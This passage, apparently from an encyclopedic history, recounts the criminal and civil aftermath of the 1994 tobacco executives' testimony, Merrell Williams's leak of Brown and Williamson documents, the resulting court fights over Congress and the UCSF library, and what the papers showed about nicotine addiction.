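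Statements about what a company did were easier to check. James Johnston also testified that Reynolds did not survey anyone under 18. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) compares this testimony with a Reynolds survey of more than 11,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17. But that survey dated from 1976 and Johnston spoke in the present tense, so it does not necessarily contradict him.

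Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat and former prosecutor, and other members of Congress first asked the Justice Department to look into the industry in May 1994. In December, Meehan sent a memo of more than 100 pages that named all seven executives as possible targets, along with other company officials, trade associations, suppliers and a law firm. He alleged perjury, fraud, false advertising, deception of Congress and federal agencies, conspiracy and racketeering. Deseret News (1994) reported that he wanted a grand jury to investigate a possible 40-year conspiracy. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. Clifford Douglas, the lawyer who had suggested the nicotine story to ABC, worked for Meehan as special counsel.

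The Justice Department showed little enthusiasm at first and gave the inquiry to prosecutors who were between cases, according to Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. The leaked Brown and Williamson papers and Wigand's evidence gave them much more material. By September 1996 prosecutors were investigating whether executives had systematically misled Congress and government agencies, and had subpoenaed about a dozen employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. Three months later grand juries were hearing evidence in Washington, Brooklyn and Manhattan. Industry executives denied any wrongdoing, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declines to File Charges in Tobacco Probe* reported.

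By 1998 the investigation had more than a dozen lawyers and about as many FBI agents, but prosecutors had given up on perjury because it was hard to prosecute anyone for a belief. They turned to false statements to the government, conspiracy to defraud, and possible tax offences connected with the Council for Tobacco Research. They notified Brown and Williamson and several of its senior executives that they were targets because of what they had told the FDA. A biotechnology company that had worked with Brown and Williamson on high-nicotine tobacco pleaded guilty to a minor charge and cooperated.

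The investigators had plenty of documents but few witnesses who could explain them. The FBI set up a website asking people who knew the industry to contact it, apparently with little success. One investigator told Bergman and Zill that more informants came from the Mafia than from the tobacco companies.

Prosecutors had five years, until April 1999, to bring charges for offences committed at the hearing. They began scaling back their inquiry that spring and let several more deadlines pass over the summer. On 22 September Attorney General Janet Reno closed the inquiry without charging anyone, according to News On 6's *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999).

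On the same day, the government sued the cigarette makers in civil court. *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (Department of Justice, 1999) alleged that the companies had denied nicotine was addictive even though they knew it was. A civil suit of this kind was easier to win than a perjury case because the government had to show only that its account was more likely than not to be true, and it could use evidence of what a company knew without proving what its chief executive believed. Michael York, a lawyer for Philip Morris, called the suit "pure politics" and said that the companies could hardly have misled the federal government about the risks of smoking. According to the Department of Justice, David Ogden, who ran its Civil Division, told reporters that his lawyers could not see the grand jury's evidence without a court order.

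### The answers in January 1998

By the start of 1998, none of the seven was still chief executive of his company. The hearing may have hastened some of the departures, but turnover alone is weak evidence of that. Brown and Williamson had bought Donald Johnston's company, for example.

The new executives needed Congress's help. In June 1997 the industry had agreed to a $368.5 billion settlement with state attorneys general and private lawyers. The deal would have limited future lawsuits, but only Congress could write those limits into law. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* reported that senators at the first hearing on the deal were angry that tobacco executives still would not admit their products were addictive. Edward Kennedy asked an industry lawyer, Meyer Koplow, whether he agreed with the settlement's warning label that cigarettes cause cancer. Koplow said he could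 not give a precise answer. He had reason to be cautious, because smokers could use an admission in the lawsuits the deal still allowed, and prosecutors could use it in the criminal investigation.

The House took longer to return to the subject. After Waxman lost his chairmanship, Bliley took over the full committee, and a senator complained in the Congressional Record (1996) that Bliley would not allow hearings on the new allegations against the industry. In 1997 the head of Liggett contradicted the 1994 testimony as part of a settlement with several states. Wyden, by then a senator, joined the American Medical Association in asking for the executives to testify again, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids in Call for New Congressional Hearings*.

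Executives from five companies testified to the House Commerce Committee on 29 January 1998. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, asked them, "Is nicotine addictive?", rather than whether they believed it was. The Media Awareness Project's *Tobacco Execs Acknowledge Addiction* reproduces a news report of the replies. "It would be," said Laurence Tisch, Andrew's father, who jointly ran Lorillard's parent company. Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, which owned R.J. Reynolds, said that it was, "under the terms that people use today". Vincent Gierer of United States Tobacco agreed, saying "that would be accurate". Several executives also acknowledged that smoking causes health problems such as lung cancer, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026).

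Goldstone's qualification let him change his company's answer without accusing James Johnston of lying, because both men could have told the truth if the meaning of "addictive" had changed after Johnston testified. But the Surgeon General had already been using the word in its modern sense for six years by then.

Geoffrey Bible of Philip Morris told Congress that he considered nicotine behaviourally but not pharmacologically addictive, as he later explained at a trial in Minnesota. He had relied on the company's chief scientist, Cathy Ellis, who had accompanied Campbell to the 1994 hearing. She had told him that nicotine had "mild pharmacological effects". The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco head says ideas of addiction have changed* reports that he compared these to the effects of Sudafed, a cold remedy. His distinction conflicts with the 1988 report, which attributed addiction to the drug itself.

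Between 1994 and 1998, the executives' incentives changed more than the science did. In 1994, an admission would have strengthened the FDA's case for regulation and helped smokers who were suing. In 1998, Congress expected an admission before it would consider protecting the companies from lawsuits. According to California Healthline's *Congress*, Goldstone said in his prepared testimony that the settlement was worthwhile for the industry only if it resolved some of the "massive litigation". Philip Morris did not openly declare smoking addictive until 13 October 1999, three weeks after Reno closed the criminal investigation.

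## How the Brown and Williamson papers got out

The first newspaper report on Brown and Williamson's internal papers appeared on 7 May 1994, about three weeks after the tobacco executives' hearing. Merrell Williams, a former employee of a law firm that was reviewing the company's files on its behalf, had secretly copied the papers from those files over about four years. By the time the papers reached the press, a Kentucky court had forbidden him to reveal them.

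### A document analyst in Louisville

Williams had a doctorate in theatre and had taught speech and drama, mostly at colleges in the South, until the early 1980s. He then tended bar, sold cars and cut roses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco*. In early 1988 Wyatt, Tarrant and Combs, the largest law firm in Kentucky, hired him as a document analyst at $9 an hour.

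Brown and Williamson had hired the firm to help it prepare for smokers' lawsuits. The firm's job was to separate the papers the company would have to hand over in discovery from those it could withhold as privileged. Analysts like Williams read through boxes of company records, classified the papers and marked sensitive ones for review. *STEALING THE TRUTH* (Pringle, 1996) reports that many concerned research on smoking and health from the 1960s and 1970s, most of it done by the British parent company. Probably few people at Brown and Williamson had seen so much of this material. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who later helped Williams, said that many of the papers were new even to Jeffrey Wigand, who had run the company's research, according to Frontline's *Richard Scruggs*.

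Williams began by scribbling notes on scraps of paper, hiding them in his socks and writing them up at home. Later he took documents out in his lunch hour and copied them. He hid the papers in an old corset under his shirt or in a slit in the lining of his overcoat, and carried a bag of crisps so that the guard would not notice the papers rustling. The guard was supposed to check bags and supervisors watched the analysts, but Williams's lawyer thought that "obviously the security wasn't much".

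Most accounts say Williams copied about 4,000 pages. Pringle writes of more than 4,000 documents, but he probably means pages, because the University of California's original collection had only 1,381 documents, and that included papers from Congress. According to the UCSF Library's *Alan Morrison Papers* (2002), the page numbers run to about 3,200 in a set that archivists think may be the one Williams returned.

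Williams smoked Kool, a Brown and Williamson brand. He said the papers horrified him because of what smoking might have done to his body, and because he feared that his job made him part of a conspiracy. In 1990 he went for a walk in the woods and came back convinced that he had a duty to make the papers public. "I am not saying that God said, 'Steal documents', but after that I did," he told Pringle. But he had started taking them well before that. In *Inside the Tobacco Deal* (Bergman and Docherty, 1998), he recalls that he became "very bold" in late 1988 and took out a whole suitcase of papers at Christmas. The walk may explain why he decided to release the papers, but not why he began taking them.

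At first Williams could not find anyone to take the papers. He approached a well-known former *Washington Post* journalist and Richard Daynard, a law professor who supported suits against the industry. "You can't do anything," Daynard told him. "You'll go to jail." Williams also failed to interest a federal prosecutor. Alan Morrison, who had founded a public-interest law group with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, could not find a lawyer to represent Williams without pay. Morrison said that anyone who helped would run a substantial risk, because the papers had come from lawyers' files.

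Williams drove two boxes to a friend's house in Florida for safekeeping. When the firm laid him off in March 1992, he carried out one last bundle with his personal belongings.

### The letter, the box and the injunction

In 1993 Williams had a quintuple heart bypass. He blamed smoking and the stress of his job, and he hired a Louisville lawyer, J. Fox DeMoisey, to seek damages. DeMoisey recognised that the papers might be privileged. Under his unusual plan, Williams would give them back and DeMoisey would ask the firm for a settlement. If it refused, he would sue and demand the same papers through discovery.

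DeMoisey wrote to the firm that July without naming his client. He said the client had copied the papers because he was "shocked at the fraud and hoax" they revealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994). He asked the firm to keep the papers handy. The proposed settlement was $750,000 for Williams and $1.75 million for his children, paid over time. Williams returned a sealed box that supposedly contained all the copies he still had.

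The firm sued in September, at first naming only an "Unknown Defendant". It accused Williams of breach of contract and other civil wrongs, and Brown and Williamson soon joined the case. A Kentucky court ordered him to hand over anything he still had and issued a temporary injunction that barred him from disclosing or using any information he had acquired at the firm. For months he could not discuss the papers even with his own lawyer. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that he eventually gave up two boxes, his computer and an inch-thick description of the documents.

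In March 1994 Williams filed his threatened suit against Brown and Williamson. On 8 April, six days before the tobacco executives testified, the Kentucky judge, Thomas Wine, acknowledged that Williams might have found information contradicting the industry's claims about smoking, but did not believe that the end justified the means. Williams still had copies of the papers in Florida, although Brown and Williamson thought, or at least hoped, that they were safe.

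### From Mississippi to Congress and the press

Williams moved back to Mississippi early in 1994 and looked for lawyers willing to fight the industry. Scruggs, who had made millions suing asbestos companies, was preparing a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, to recover the cost of treating poor people made ill by smoking. They met Williams through another lawyer, Don Barrett. Scruggs first saw Williams at a restaurant in Jackson. Williams seemed ill and had been drinking. He asked two or three times whether Scruggs was from the FBI, and did not admit that he had any documents.

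It took him two or three months to trust them and bring Scruggs to Orlando, Florida, to see the papers. They included a 1963 memo in which Brown and Williamson's general counsel called nicotine addictive. "These guys are toast," Scruggs told him. Moore flew down that night. Scruggs said they had first meant to use the documents in their lawsuit, but decided the papers contradicted what the executives had just told Congress and belonged with the subcommittee.

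About ten days later Scruggs and Moore flew to Washington in Scruggs's plane and delivered two large boxes to Henry Waxman. Scruggs remembered the delivery as a month after the hearing, but it was probably a little sooner, because Waxman wrote to Brown and Williamson on 5 May that his subcommittee had "recently learned" of its nicotine research. Scruggs told Waxman that the papers came from a whistleblower and left him to infer that they were stolen. Waxman hung back, "almost as if it was radioactive", but his staff went through the boxes eagerly. Scruggs and Moore later gave copies to the Justice Department and the FDA.

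Giving the papers to Congress also helped the Mississippi lawsuit. If the lawyers had only produced them in court, Brown and Williamson could have demanded them back before anyone else saw them. Recovering them was much harder once the press and Congress had copies. When Frontline pointed out that the papers had ended up online and eventually become admissible, Scruggs replied, "we were not sorry to see that happen."

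*The New York Times* published the first story on 7 May. Its reporter, Philip Hilts, said he had received documents from an unnamed member of Congress. Waxman is the obvious candidate, and Scruggs guessed that they had come from Waxman's office, though a *Frontline* interviewer suggested the FDA. On 8 May Waxman said on National Public Radio that his subcommittee had received papers "evidently stolen" from a law firm. *The Washington Post* followed on 14 May, and *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* also obtained copies.

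On 12 May a FedEx box reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine and tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. It held about 4,000 pages, roughly ten times as much as Hilts had seen. The name on the return address was "Mr. Butts", a character in the comic strip *Doonesbury* who tries to talk children into smoking. Bergman and Docherty say the sender was someone from Mississippi. Scruggs denied that he or Moore had sent it, though he joked that he might be "subject to a paternity suit".

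ABC's "Day One" ran the first national television story on 19 May, with Walt Bogdanich again as producer. Glantz appeared in the programme, but ABC did not identify him as the source of the papers. Glantz (2025) explains in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* that he wanted time to write about the papers before he had to deal with lawsuits.

### The subpoenas to Congress

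Brown and Williamson suspected Williams at once and obtained an order for him to give a deposition in Louisville. He did not appear, and was reportedly hiding in Mississippi, where he had hired a criminal defence lawyer. The company also obtained subpoenas against Waxman, Ron Wyden and several news organisations. The subpoenas to the two congressmen required them to bring their copies of the documents to the offices of the company's lawyers and sit for a deposition in which only those lawyers could ask questions. Waxman said he had never heard of a congressional committee being subpoenaed by the target of its own investigation.

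The congressmen moved their part of the dispute to a federal court in Washington and asked it to cancel the subpoenas. They relied on the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about any speech or debate in either house. Courts had long extended this protection to other legislative work, including investigations.

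In *Maddox v. Williams*, Greene (1994) ruled for the congressmen on 6 June. He reasoned that Congress needs information to make laws sensibly, so investigating is part of legislating, and that the company was directly interfering with an investigation into itself. Handing over copies might also reveal who had supplied them, which could discourage other informants. It made no difference that Williams might have taken the papers unlawfully, because earlier courts had let committees use improperly obtained material as long as their members had played no part in the wrongdoing. Brown and Williamson did not accuse Waxman or Wyden of taking part.

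Greene also argued, more broadly, that the papers the company called stolen goods could also be seen as a whistleblower's evidence that it had hidden the dangers of its products. If companies could get documents back just by calling them stolen, any company could bury evidence of fraud or contamination by complaining about how it came out. He suspected that the company was trying to intimidate Williams and Congress. He also held that the constitutional supremacy of federal law prevented a Kentucky court from making such demands of Congress.

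Brown and Williamson, represented by Kenneth Starr, appealed, arguing that the clause mainly protects members of Congress from being sued and that a request to copy its own papers threatened nobody. The appeals court rejected this too on 15 August 1995. Silberman (1995), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, noted that the clause says members shall not be "questioned" and does not mention lawsuits. It covers documents as well as testimony, because the papers a committee holds can reveal what it is investigating and what it might do next. It did not matter that copying the papers would take little time, because a judge should not have to measure how much each subpoena would disturb a committee's work.

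The appeals judges were much less sympathetic to Williams. They assumed the papers were stolen and privileged, and said nobody could seriously want to encourage Americans to steal documents for Congress. Silberman doubted that Congress could always keep such material, and asked what would happen if someone stole a psychiatrist's records about an unpopular person and gave them to a committee. Members might even be open to prosecution for knowingly receiving stolen property.

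Brown and Williamson still lost because copying the papers would not have repaired the harm it complained of. The company already had the originals, and Scruggs had come forward as the person who delivered the papers to Congress. It could protect its claim to privilege by trying to stop others from using the papers, which did not require its own copies. The court therefore left open whether a rightful owner could ever recover stolen papers from Congress. It rejected Greene's argument about federal supremacy and distanced itself from his comments on the company's motives.

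The ruling protected Congress's files but not Williams. Rogers (2007) relied on it as precedent for the principle that the clause protects written legislative materials, in a case about the government's search of a congressman's office. According to Pringle, the separate subpoenas to journalists also failed.

### The box in the library

By the time the appeals court ruled, anyone with an internet connection could read the papers, largely because Glantz had run out of space. He had been keeping the box on the floor of his tiny office, and reporters kept asking to see it. "My only concern was that my office was too crowded," he told Weiner (1996) in *The Cigarette Papers*. So he put the box in the university library, which already had an archive on tobacco policy.

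The library let only one reader use the papers at a time, and a waiting list soon formed. Karen Butter, the deputy director, suggested scanning them onto a CD-ROM, and the library later decided to put them on the web too. She wanted to relieve the staff and protect the documents, but her plan also changed the university's legal position.

Brown and Williamson did not learn where the box was until January 1995, when a lawyer for plaintiffs in Mississippi tried to use the papers in court. He said he did not need discovery to get them because they were already public at the UCSF library. In early February the company sent Barbara Caulfield, a lawyer and former federal judge, with a team of investigators. After reading the papers, she declared them stolen and demanded them back. The company also wanted the library to close the collection in the meantime and name everyone who had seen it. When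 the library refused, the company sued. Glantz said the demand had settled any doubt that the papers were genuine.

Private investigators watched the reading room through its glass walls and refused to leave when the library asked them to. The university agreed to suspend access until the court ruled, and both sides had the papers moved to the campus police office.

In court, Brown and Williamson said it wanted its stolen property back. Christopher Patti, the university's lawyer, replied that UCSF had only copies, so nothing was missing from the company's files and the company was really trying to stop people from learning what was in them. An order to keep the library from releasing the papers would therefore be a prior restraint, meaning it would block publication in advance. American judges have rarely granted such orders since the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing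 the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Patti said the comparison became much clearer once the library was preparing to publish the Brown and Williamson papers. If they had still been in a box in Glantz's office, the case would have looked more like a property dispute.

The university also argued that the papers were already in the public domain and that scholars should be able to read them, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *litigation documents*. The San Francisco Superior Court ruled in the university's favour on 25 May 1995, and the library says the decision rested on the public's "right to know". *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site* records that an appeals court refused on 23 June to delay the release and that the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June.

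A company spokesman complained that people could now "steal documents and launder them through the U.C.S.F. library". Even Weiner, who admired the university's stand, found this hard to dispute. The papers were public partly because someone had broken a confidence and partly because the library had let people read them, and the university then gave the fact that they were public as a reason not to return them. The ruling left each judge to decide whether juries could see the papers.

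The library began posting the papers within 24 hours and continued into August, until about 8,000 pages were online. It posted the set from Waxman first, because someone had already scanned it. In the first five weeks, users requested more than 52,000 documents. *The New York Times* had quoted extracts chosen by its reporter and editors, and readers could now check the context.

More than two dozen commercial publishers turned down *The Cigarette Papers*, the book in which Glantz and four colleagues analysed the documents. Glantz's agent said company lawyers had scared them off, though several editors told Weiner that they had simply doubted it would sell. An editor at Oxford University Press admitted that the press was reluctant to fight the industry. The New Press consulted ten lawyers, who all predicted a lawsuit that the company could use to bankrupt the publisher even if the publisher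 was in the right. The University of California Press took the book, partly because the university had already defended the papers in court. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* ignored its lawyers' warnings and published five articles by Glantz's group in July 1995, after sending them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three.

### Was Williams a thief?

Williams freely admitted taking the papers and sometimes called himself a thief. According to Brown and Williamson, he had signed two agreements never to disclose clients' documents. He also told the firm that employed him that he was returning his copies, but he kept another set and later gave it away in defiance of a court order.

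His defenders answered that he had copied information and left the originals in place. This argument helped the university more than it helped him, because the university, unlike him, had made no promise of secrecy. The word "stolen" still mattered in front of a jury. The Clarion-Ledger (1999) reported that the judge at a Mississippi trial that year barred tobacco lawyers from using it to describe the documents and preferred "taken with or without authorization".

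The breach of privilege is a more serious charge. The privilege belonged to Brown and Williamson, and Williams had no right to waive it. Nobody could safely confide in a lawyer if any clerk who disapproved might publish the file. A judge is supposed to decide whether the crime-fraud exception applies, but Williams decided for himself. But plaintiffs had little hope of meeting the test for the exception without a leak like his. According to lists in the UCSF Library's collection, Brown and Williamson dropped its claim to privilege over some of the documents, so at least part of what Williams took did not need that protection.

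The company also said that he took a biased selection of papers. He did choose what to copy, but Brown and Williamson had the rest of its files and could publish whatever it thought would correct a misleading impression. In May 1994 it released some research commissioned by its sister company, which it said showed that nicotine was not addictive.

The company said that Williams was never interested in public health and only wanted money. Former colleagues swore affidavits against him, and one called him "a conniving opportunist with an ulterior motive for everything he does". Their affidavits are less reliable because they worked at a firm that was suing him. His $2.5 million demand is stronger evidence for the company's claim, because the firm would almost certainly have insisted on his silence if it had paid. But he had tried to give the papers to a journalist and to campaigners in 1990,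 three years before he asked the firm for anything. He probably wanted both to expose the company and to be paid for what he believed it had done to him.

Scruggs's help looked worse. He provided a $110,000 house in Ocean Springs, Mississippi, a $15,000 sailing boat and $3,000 a month for more than a year. *The American Lawyer* also reported two cars, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. Scruggs stood to earn a very large fee if Mississippi won, and the papers were valuable evidence for its case. Brown and Williamson alleged that he had bought them.

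Both men denied that there was a deal. Scruggs said the money was a loan to a man who was ill, broke and under attack from a powerful company, and that Williams had agreed to repay it one day. In a deposition, a company lawyer asked Williams why anyone would pay him $3,000 a month to do nothing. "Because I'm a good-looking sonofabitch!" he answered. The arrangement gave the company an easy way to attack Williams's credibility, though it does not prove that Scruggs paid for the papers. His credibility mattered less than a witness's would have, because the papers were Brown and Williamson's own and nobody had to trust him to believe what its executives and scientists had written. He was not called to testify at the 1999 trial, although jurors were expected to see the documents.

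No prosecutor ever charged Williams, though Judge Wine had said his actions "could constitute" crimes. Brown and Williamson sued Williams for more than $1 million and also sued Scruggs, who said its investigators followed him and his family. In 1996 Williams still risked jail for contempt of court because he would not say how the papers had become public. The company eventually dropped both suits, and the two men agreed to give up their claims against it. Scruggs paid Williams $1.5 million as part of the settlement, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by the Los Angeles Times.

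By then he had spent years in litigation. He was taking medication for depression and believed that the company had tapped his phone. "I'm a professional defendant," he told Pringle. Some of his troubles predated the lawsuits, since he had been divorced twice and had lost his teaching career before he copied much, if anything. He later lived quietly in the Virgin Islands, Florida and Mississippi, and died of a heart attack in November 2013.

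## What the Brown and Williamson papers showed

The best-known document that Williams copied is a memo that Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel, wrote on 17 July 1963. A committee of scientists was then preparing the first Surgeon General's report on smoking, and Yeaman was working out how the industry should respond. He had also been reading new nicotine research funded by the British parent company, and he had high hopes for a cigarette filter that his colleague Robert Griffith was developing.

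After quoting the researchers on nicotine's benefits, Yeaman added, "Moreover, nicotine is addictive." He concluded that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". He listed lung cancer among the "unattractive side effects" that he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would report, and said the industry challenged the charge. He hoped to prove that nothing in smoke caused cancer, but thought "the odds are greatly against success". The commentary in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, which reproduces long extracts, goes too far in claiming that he admitted cigarettes cause lung cancer.

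Yeaman wanted the industry to spend heavily on finding out what caused lung cancer and, if necessary, to remove it from smoke. He also suggested a voluntary warning on the pack, partly because it would secure the assumption-of-risk defence against people who smoked from then on. He worried more about earlier smokers, because a jury might decide that such a smoker had been careless but had been "lulled by the seller", who was more to blame for not making the product safe. The industry did not adopt the warning, and federal law imposed one in 1966.

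### The parent company's nicotine research

British-American Tobacco had a commercial reason to study nicotine, because people might take the new tranquillisers on the market instead of smoking. Sir Charles Ellis, the board's science adviser, told a company research conference in Southampton, England, in 1962 that "smoking is a habit of addiction" and called nicotine "a very fine drug". The company then hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, whose scientists in Geneva wrote a series of reports in 1963, including two from a study called Project Hippo.

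According to the FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996), Battelle's scientists found that nicotine was better than tranquillisers in some respects, because it helped the body respond to stress and regulated weight. Their paper "A Tentative Hypothesis on Nicotine Addiction", dated 30 May 1963, tried to explain why smokers find it hard to stop. Nicotine stimulates the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland, which help to control the body's hormones. The paper suggested that when a long-term smoker goes without nicotine, the hypothalamus becomes much less able to trigger the release of a stress hormone, and the smoker craves nicotine because the body is trying to restore its balance. This mechanism was a guess, but the scientists took it for granted that nicotine was addictive.

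British-American Tobacco's researchers discussed nicotine for another two decades, and became somewhat more careful about how they described it. At a meeting in Montreal in October 1967, they agreed that smoking was "an addictive habit attributable to nicotine". On the copy of the minutes that Congress released, somebody had changed "an addictive habit" to "a habit" by hand. The FDA also quoted 1978 notes by S. J. Green, the company's research director and a board member. Green wrote that addiction to cigarettes "removes freedom of choice from many individuals", the opposite of what tobacco lawyers later told juries.

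In 1974 company scientists reported that smokers adjusted their puffing to get the nicotine they wanted, about 0.8 milligrams per cigarette, regardless of what a smoking machine had measured. This finding weakens William Campbell's later argument to Congress about filters and air holes, because a smoker can draw harder on a weak cigarette.

### Disease and safer cigarettes

The evidence about disease is less direct. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the first of the five articles by Glantz's group in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, concludes that both companies had recognised more than 30 years earlier that smoke was "biologically active". It takes this to mean, for example, that smoke can cause cancer, but the phrase is broader. The companies' behaviour is more revealing. Glantz said in Frontline's *Stanton Glantz* that the companies ran huge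 experiments to find what in cigarettes caused cancer so that they could do something about it. They would hardly have spent so much on this if they had thought there was probably nothing to find.

Yeaman hoped that Griffith's filter would remove the suspect parts of smoke and still deliver "a nice jolt of nicotine". He wanted to beat Lorillard, whose Kent cigarettes had a filter that some smokers believed made them safer. But he thought that if the filter worked, Brown and Williamson would have a strong moral obligation to share it with competitors. A few years later British-American Tobacco tried a product called Ariel, which contained no tobacco and gave the user nicotine without smoke. According to Frontline's *Act I, Scene 2*, the dose was overpowering and the company quietly dropped the project.

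The companies deserve credit for this attempt to make smoking less dangerous. But they could not easily advertise a safer cigarette without implying that their ordinary ones were unsafe. And in Ariel, as in the substitute that DeNoble later sought at Philip Morris, the designers removed almost everything except nicotine's effect.

### Lawyers and the research files

By the 1980s lawyers were deciding which research Brown and Williamson should know about. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1* quotes a memo of 12 June 1984 by Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer: "Direct lawyer involvement is needed in all BAT activities pertaining to smoking and health". In February 1986 Wells reviewed the parent company's research and singled out a project that would apparently examine how smoke particles stay in the airways. "Such data could be used by the plaintiff," he warned. He attached a list of projects to exclude.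 If Brown and Williamson never received the results, it would have nothing to hand over in discovery.

Wells had already turned to the existing files. In a memo of 17 January 1985 headed "Document Retention", he recorded asking a colleague to have listed papers pulled, boxed and stored in the basement, after which they would consider shipping the papers to British-American Tobacco. The colleague was to tell his staff that this was an effort to remove "deadwood", and that nobody should make "any notes, memos or lists". Frontline's *Act III, Scene 2* says the deadwood included Project Janus, a set of studies on the biological effects of cigarettes, and that the company hoped American courts could not reach the papers in England.

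Companies do clear out old files, and sending papers abroad does not destroy them. The ban on notes is harder to explain innocently, because anyone moving records for ordinary reasons would want to know where they had gone. Frontline could not establish whether the staff carried out the plan.

*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) analysed how the company's lawyers responded to the threat of such suits. One method was to send damaging research to the legal department and claim it was privileged. Judge Sarokin had accused the industry of doing much the same with the special projects.

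A companion article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), describes the lawyers' part in choosing which research the industry supported. The relationship between lawyers and researchers could be close. Weiner reports that in 1979 Henry Rothschild, a professor at Louisiana State University, sent a tobacco lawyer a paper he hoped to publish in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and said he would wait for comments before submitting it. When Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the industry in the government's fraud case in 2006, she wrote that its lawyers had "played an absolutely central role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

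### The journal articles and the book

Glantz's co-authors were Lisa Bero, Deborah Barnes, Peter Hanauer, who had a law degree, and John Slade, a physician. The group considered all the documents available to them, instead of a sample, from the box sent by "Mr. Butts", the papers released by Congress and the private papers of a former British-American Tobacco officer. The box and the congressional papers probably both came from Williams, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are authentic. The officer's papers were a separate source, and Brown and Williamson had in effect vouched for the box by demanding it back. Glantz also argued that the documents were consistent with each other and with what outside scientists later discovered. The group's 1996 book, *The Cigarette Papers*, includes statements by Brown and Williamson, a list of the available documents and a section on the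 limitations of the evidence.

*Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covers 1962 to 1984. It finds that employees of both companies consistently believed people used tobacco for nicotine's effect as a drug, and that they wrote openly about addiction in the early years. It also reports little sign of research into nicotine's taste or flavour. This fits poorly with the industry's claim that it blended tobaccos for taste, but it may partly reflect where the papers came from, because files gathered for smoking and health lawsuits were less likely to include studies of flavour.

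*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* argues that if the companies had really doubted that smoking was addictive and caused disease, they would not have feared that new research would help their opponents. This is the group's most ambitious argument, and it is persuasive but a little too strong. A company that sincerely doubted the case against it could still fear that an ambiguous result would mislead a jury. Yeaman's memo is better evidence of belief, because he was giving his opinion to colleagues.

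*AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), published in the British medical journal *The Lancet*, pointed out that newspapers had reported most of the findings a year earlier, and was sceptical of the American Medical Association's "holy war" on tobacco. The association had refused to endorse the 1964 Surgeon General's report and then accepted $18 million from tobacco companies for research over nine years, according to Weiner. Its entire board had now signed an editorial urging researchers to refuse the industry's money. *The Lancet* was right about the earlier coverage, but the articles gave doctors a much fuller account of the evidence than the newspapers had.

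A week after the articles appeared, the House Appropriations Committee moved to end the National Cancer Institute grant that had helped pay for them. It objected that the grant fell outside the institute's proper work. The committee's staff director was a former Philip Morris lobbyist. Health groups supported Glantz, who kept the grant but lost several months defending it.

### What the company knew in the summer of 1963

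What Brown and Williamson knew around the time of Yeaman's memo can be compared closely with what it told the public. The cigarette makers' "Frank Statement" of January 1954, which ran in 448 newspapers, said that no serious medical research should be "disregarded or lightly dismissed", according to Investigating Power, a website on investigative journalism. Nine years later the scientific director of the industry's research committee, Clarence Cook Little, was still telling the public that the case against smoking was "not proven". Yeaman privately said the committee had been "conceived as a public relations gesture".

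On 28 June 1963 Ellis sent Yeaman the Battelle research. The Surgeon General's committee had asked the industry for relevant information, but in a cable of 3 July, which Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3* reproduces, Yeaman called submitting either the Battelle work or Griffith's filter research "undesirable". Two weeks later he wrote the memo calling nicotine addictive. On 5 August he sent the Hippo reports to R.J. Reynolds, a competitor. The Surgeon General's committee never received them, and in January 1964 it classed smoking as "habituating".

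These documents show that the company's most senior lawyer believed nicotine was addictive and chose to keep the supporting research from the government. He was willing to give it to a rival, so he can hardly have been protecting a trade secret. His remark about the business of selling nicotine also suggests that the company did not regard the drug's effect as incidental, which the FDA later needed to show. Evidence about product design would be stronger still, because a lawyer's description of the business does not determine how its products are designed.

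The papers do not prove that Brown and Williamson told an outright lie in 1963. Little's "not proven" was about disease, and Yeaman himself thought proof was likely rather than complete. But the phrase was misleading, and he hoped the industry would stop using it. The research might not have changed the 1964 report, because Battelle had offered only a hypothesis about physical dependence, which experts then expected an addictive drug to cause. Still, the committee never saw the research, so it could not consider it. The memo also makes it much harder for the company to say that the idea of addiction had come only from its critics.

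### Brown and Williamson's defence

The company complained to the FDA that Yeaman's memo was stolen and privileged. Both were serious objections to using the memo in court, but neither gave any reason to doubt that it was genuine. The agency answered that the memo was already public and therefore no longer confidential.

Brown and Williamson also said its critics had taken the papers out of context, and it dismissed Yeaman's statement as a departure from the company's position. The rest of the memo makes him look more conscientious, since he argued for a warning and for serious cancer research, but he did not take back what he said about nicotine. Others made similar statements. The FDA cited more than 75 documents from Brown and Williamson and British-American Tobacco, and Brown and Williamson contested the agency's reading of only a few.

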